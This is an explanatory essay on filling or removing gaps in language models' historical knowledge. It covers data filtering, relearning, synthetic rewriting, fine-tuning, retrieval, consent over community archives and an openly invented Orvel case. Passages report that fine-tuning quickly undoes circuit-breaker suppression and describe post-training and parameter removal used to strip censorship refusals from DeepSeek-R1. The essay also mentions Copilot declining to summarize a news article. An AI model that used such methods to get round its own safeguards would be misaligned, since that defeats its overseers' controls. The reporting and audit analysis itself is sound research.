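The closest controlled evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to create a gap in models' knowledge that nobody could easily fill, so that people could not use openly released models to learn about biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter removed every document with two or more terms from a keyword list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

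They also trained an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of such text. That model resembles one with suppressed knowledge, because it had learned the material before later training kept it from using it. The scores below come from the models' download page, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test.

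| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, each option scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stronger filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Stronger filter, then a weaker one in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

On the second biology test, the model that had never trained on the filtered text and the model that had learned it before circuit breaking suppressed it both scored 24.4%. An auditor with only those scores could not tell omission from suppression. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not improve. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific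 text.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much text it takes to close such a gap. They trained small models, with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia without its biology articles. The models then needed 85 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model, or 92 million if the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model trained on everything and then made to forget biology needed 13 million.

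An auditor who can fine-tune a model could therefore treat knowledge that returns quickly, or after unrelated training, as a sign of suppression. Slow relearning is weaker evidence of omission, because suppression may also cause it. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining makes it harder to teach later than filtering does.

A deliberate gap in a model's training data need not be permanent if someone still has the missing text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. On tests involving viruses, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results was 0.116 lower for a filtered model than for an unfiltered one. Fine-tuning the filtered model on a mixture of viral and other measurements reduced the difference to 0.063. Further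 training on the withheld data left no measurable difference.

Filling a gap in history should be easier than filling one in biology because there is less to add. The biology tests covered a whole technical field, while an account of Thiaroye would add a few dozen facts to subjects that a model's training already partly covered, such as colonial armies and military camps. But O'Brien and colleagues could draw on 24,453 documents for their retraining tests, from a project whose datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make. Few local massacres have even a hundred documents. There may also be no agreed death toll for an event, whereas biologists mostly agree on the answers to the test questions.

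O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering creates durable gaps only in precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. Filtering seems to work poorly on general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. If they are right, a missing name or death toll would be hard to put back, but a model's tone about colonial rule would be easy to change. Waight and colleagues shifted a model's tone with a few thousand scripted articles, which is consistent with this.

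### Adding accounts and training again

Retraining from the beginning is the most thorough remedy because it lets a developer restore missing pages along with related material. It also takes the most computing. Each Deep Ignorance model was trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times the 305 million used to try to refill the gap, and OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra. A developer is unlikely to repeat such a run for one event, so the omission will probably last until the next model. Even then, a few restored pages may not be enough, since BLOOM-176B scored poorly on trivia that few documents covered.

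Further pretraining takes much less compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, it took about 17 hours on two GPUs for 305 million tokens. However, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found simple further pretraining on a small collection ineffective. It instead uses a language model to expand the collection into a much larger one, then trains on that.

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much accuracy improves when a text is expanded into more rewrites. They had a model rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages in seven formats, including a teacher's explanation and a discussion between two readers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the rewrites, then answered 974 questions without seeing the passages. Its accuracy was 58.2% with five rewrites per passage and 70.74% with 27. The largest test used 3,200 rewrites per passage, for a total of about 120 million tokens, or 4,000 times the length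 of the originals. The model had probably trained on some of these Wikipedia pages before, so an event missing from its training data might need more rewriting to reach the same accuracy.

Rewriting has a serious drawback for contested history. A model trained on three thousand versions of one survivor's testimony could learn the survivor's mistaken date as firmly as if thousands of people had reported it. One of the seven formats also calls for consequences that the passage does not state. The rewriting model is instructed to keep strictly to the text, but it could easily give a massacre a motive or an aftermath that appears in no source. A developer could reduce these risks by naming the source of each claim in every version and by dividing the rewrites among rival accounts in proportions that historians can defend.

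### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning on questions and answers is quicker to set up, but it can make a model worse at facts it already knew, as Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found a similar problem with fine-tuning on descriptions of new people. The model's performance on people from pretraining dropped rapidly, while it learned the new people slowly. Mixing old examples into the new data only partly helped.

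Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known at the start. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the unfamiliar facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the fall.

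Their remedy, self-distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in the fine-tuning. It then trains the new version to minimize:

total loss = loss on the new examples + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

The divergence measures how much the two versions' word probabilities differ, and λ sets its weight. With λ at 1, the model learned nearly as many new facts as before, and accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points. On a more ordinary set of 15,000 instructions, the method reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

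Kaplan and colleagues also investigated why models forget. After being trained on the claim that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. This suggests that new facts interfere with old ones about similar names. Forgetting grew with the number of new facts, so teaching a model about one massacre should do little harm, but a project that added thousands of village histories could make the model less accurate about neighboring villages.

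Kaplan and colleagues also found that when they updated only the model's attention layers, which pass information between words, it learned just 1% of the new facts but kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones. That makes the method useless for filling an omission. It might work for removing a refusal, which requires changing how the model answers without teaching it anything new, but they did not test it on refusals.

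Knowledge editing is narrower still. As Tang and colleagues describe it, an editing method either finds where a model stores a fact and changes those weights, or keeps corrections in a separate module. This suits an isolated fact, such as who holds an office. An account of Thiaroye involves a pay dispute, a shooting, a trial and conflicting death tolls, all related. Editing the toll to 300 would replace one side's figure with another's and leave the model unable to explain the difference. The edit also might not carry over to questions that call the event a mutiny.

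### Supplying documents with the question

A model can use a document to answer questions about an event it never learned about. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with the question. This is a weakness when the goal is to keep dangerous knowledge from a model, but it is the study's most encouraging result for anyone trying to fill a historical omission.

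Supplying documents helped much less for models with circuit breaking, which resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. A document may therefore fill an omission but not remove suppression. Copilot, for example, declined to summarize an article on the Gaza war. An auditor could use this difference as another test to distinguish omission from suppression, although a model that fails even when given the document may be bad at reading the language.

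In most products, a search tool chooses the documents, and it may depend on the same uneven record as the training corpus. In an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims favorable to China. Given ordinary prompts, the tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language, since state-sponsored content heavily influences Mandarin websites.

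Search is probably only part of the cause, because models also favor the Chinese government more in Chinese when they answer from training alone. The audit used only ten claims. Still, a search in a language whose web content is censored will often return the official account, and a link to a source can make that account look better established than an answer from training alone.

### Removing a refusal

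A developer can remove a refusal without finding any new historical evidence. If the refusal comes from a guardrail or a system prompt, the developer can change the guardrail or prompt without altering the model. If it comes from post-training, the developer can train the model on examples of good answers. The main obstacle may be legal or political, as it is for a Chinese provider under the Interim Measures. Outsiders can make the change only if the weights are public.

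In 2025, the search company Perplexity AI gave DeepSeek-R1 further post-training to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, according to the resulting model's download page, *R1 1776*. The company tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages and reported that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as the original's. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the training used 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and that Perplexity did not disclose where it got the factual answers.

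That secrecy matters to an auditor because a correct detail about a massacre from R1 1776 may have come from either DeepSeek's corpus or Perplexity's answers. The same detail from the original R1, without web search, would be better evidence that DeepSeek's corpus contained it. Casademunt and colleagues used honesty training on unrelated matters, which avoids this problem.

Later tests showed that the removal was less reliable in use than in development. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The compressed version that Perplexity had been serving to customers still refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version did not refuse. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025. Anyone who removes a refusal therefore has to test the exact version that people will use.

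*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites other groups that fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 on factual answers or removed the parameters most associated with censorship. It concludes that R1's censorship can be changed but is more than a thin layer over a neutral model. DeepSeek's app also had filters on its servers, which changing the model's weights would not remove. A model that stops refusing can still repeat official accounts from its training data, or invent details that the data lacked.

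### A shooting recorded in one language

The following example is invented. In 1951, police shot striking salt workers in a village called Orvel. National newspapers reported that four people had died in a boiler explosion. The only other records are 60 pages of minutes from the workers' cooperative and 12 taped interviews with survivors, all in a language with 40,000 speakers. When asked what happened in Orvel in 1951, a model describes the boiler explosion. With web search turned on, it gives the same answer and links to a newspaper.

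The cooperative begins by digitizing the minutes. Text-recognition software misreads many of the language's letters, and models learn much less from poorly transcribed pages, so two speakers transcribe them by hand. The cooperative also has to decide who may see the names of witnesses. Open Knowledge Foundation's *How to digitise a physical archive to work strategically with AI* (2026) describes AVANCSO, a real organization that faces similar choices. Its documentation center holds records of social and Indigenous movements during decades of war in Central America. The anthropologist Alejandro Flores Aguilar is planning how to preserve them, and such organizations face questions about security and control over data as well as scanning.

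A developer next needs permission to use these sources. The cooperative allows training on the minutes. The survivors' families let visitors listen to the tapes but let no one copy them, because the speakers name the officers who fired and some of the officers' descendants still live nearby.

Even with the minutes online, a user who asks in English will at first get the newspaper story, because the search tool matches English words and few other sites link to the cooperative's page. An English summary on the page, with every spelling of the village's name, would give the tool words to match.

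Training takes more preparation. The developer exempts the minutes from a filter that removes text in small languages, and has speakers of the original language check translations into the national language and English. The minutes are about 30,000 tokens long, the same as the 200 passages in *SPA*, and rewriting each passage 27 times would produce about a million tokens. The developer also adds the newspaper reports, labeled as such, so that the model can explain the disagreement.

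The developer then tests the model again without web search:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the minutes, asked in English | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| The same facts, asked in the local language | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Facts found only on the tapes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Facts about neighboring villages | 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Invented shootings the model says it has no record of | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

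The model has learned about Orvel, though less reliably in the language of the people whose history it is. It cannot answer from the tapes, which is what the families intended. The last row is the most worrying because the model now describes police shootings in villages where none took place. A developer who tested only the facts in the minutes would have missed this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which models became more likely to produce newly learned answers even in irrelevant contexts. The developer could add accounts of strikes that ended peacefully and test again.

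If the model had already learned about the shooting and refused to discuss it, the developer could have changed the policy and retested without the transcription, translation and negotiations.

### Records that communities withhold

The families' decision about the tapes raises an objection to filling gaps at all, because some people do not want their records in training data. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) explains that researchers, governments and churches collected information on Indigenous peoples without consent. Institutions later published and digitized much of it, and anything openly accessible is now likely to be scraped for AI training. Adding these records to a corpus can mean using the communities' information without their consent again.

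UNSW (2025) describes this happening to digital records of First Nations cultural heritage in Australia. Its researchers warn that the practice strips cultural expressions of their context and the protocols for their use, and allows misleading or disrespectful copies. In Manila Bulletin's *Data sovereignty is youth sovereignty* (2025), an Indigenous youth leader argues that communities should decide what data people collect about them, who may use it and on what conditions. The leader calls consent "an ongoing relationship". That is hard to reconcile with training, because nobody can reliably remove what a model learned from a recording from its weights, even if an archive withdraws the recording at a community's request.

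Archivists have started to write rules around this problem. Lo (2026), in *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol*, proposes "no access without control", under which an archive would not open its collections to irreversible training unless it kept real control over them and a record of where the material came from. Lo's essay *Memory Without Origin* (2026) argues that training permanently ends an institution's ability to govern how a model uses its collections, unless a contract protects that ability beforehand. The essay also warns about deals that exchange digitization for training rights. A small archive like Orvel's might find such an offer hard to refuse, because it may have no other way to pay for scanning.

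Other librarians put more weight on openness. In *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests*, a message to colleagues in libraries and museums, Padilla (2026) finds an argument from the Authors Alliance more convincing than the Virginia protocol. But Padilla would make exceptions for material that carries responsibilities to a community, such as Indigenous data and oral histories. That distinction would fit Orvel, where the minutes record a public dispute and the tapes contain private testimony.

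Withholding records can do harm. If the cooperative had also refused to share the minutes, the model would have kept repeating the boiler explosion story, which the police wanted people to believe. That might have harmed other villagers who wanted the shooting known, so it matters who speaks for the community. An outside auditor cannot settle that question, and should ask whether a gap reflects a decision to withhold records before reporting it as a fault.

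Search is a compromise, because an archive that supplies documents with each question can set conditions on their use and later withdraw the documents. The provider would have to agree not to keep copies or train on them. Even that is more access to the tapes than the families want to allow. With the families' consent, the developer could teach the model only that the interviews exist, that the people interviewed dispute the newspapers' account, and whom to ask about hearing the tapes.
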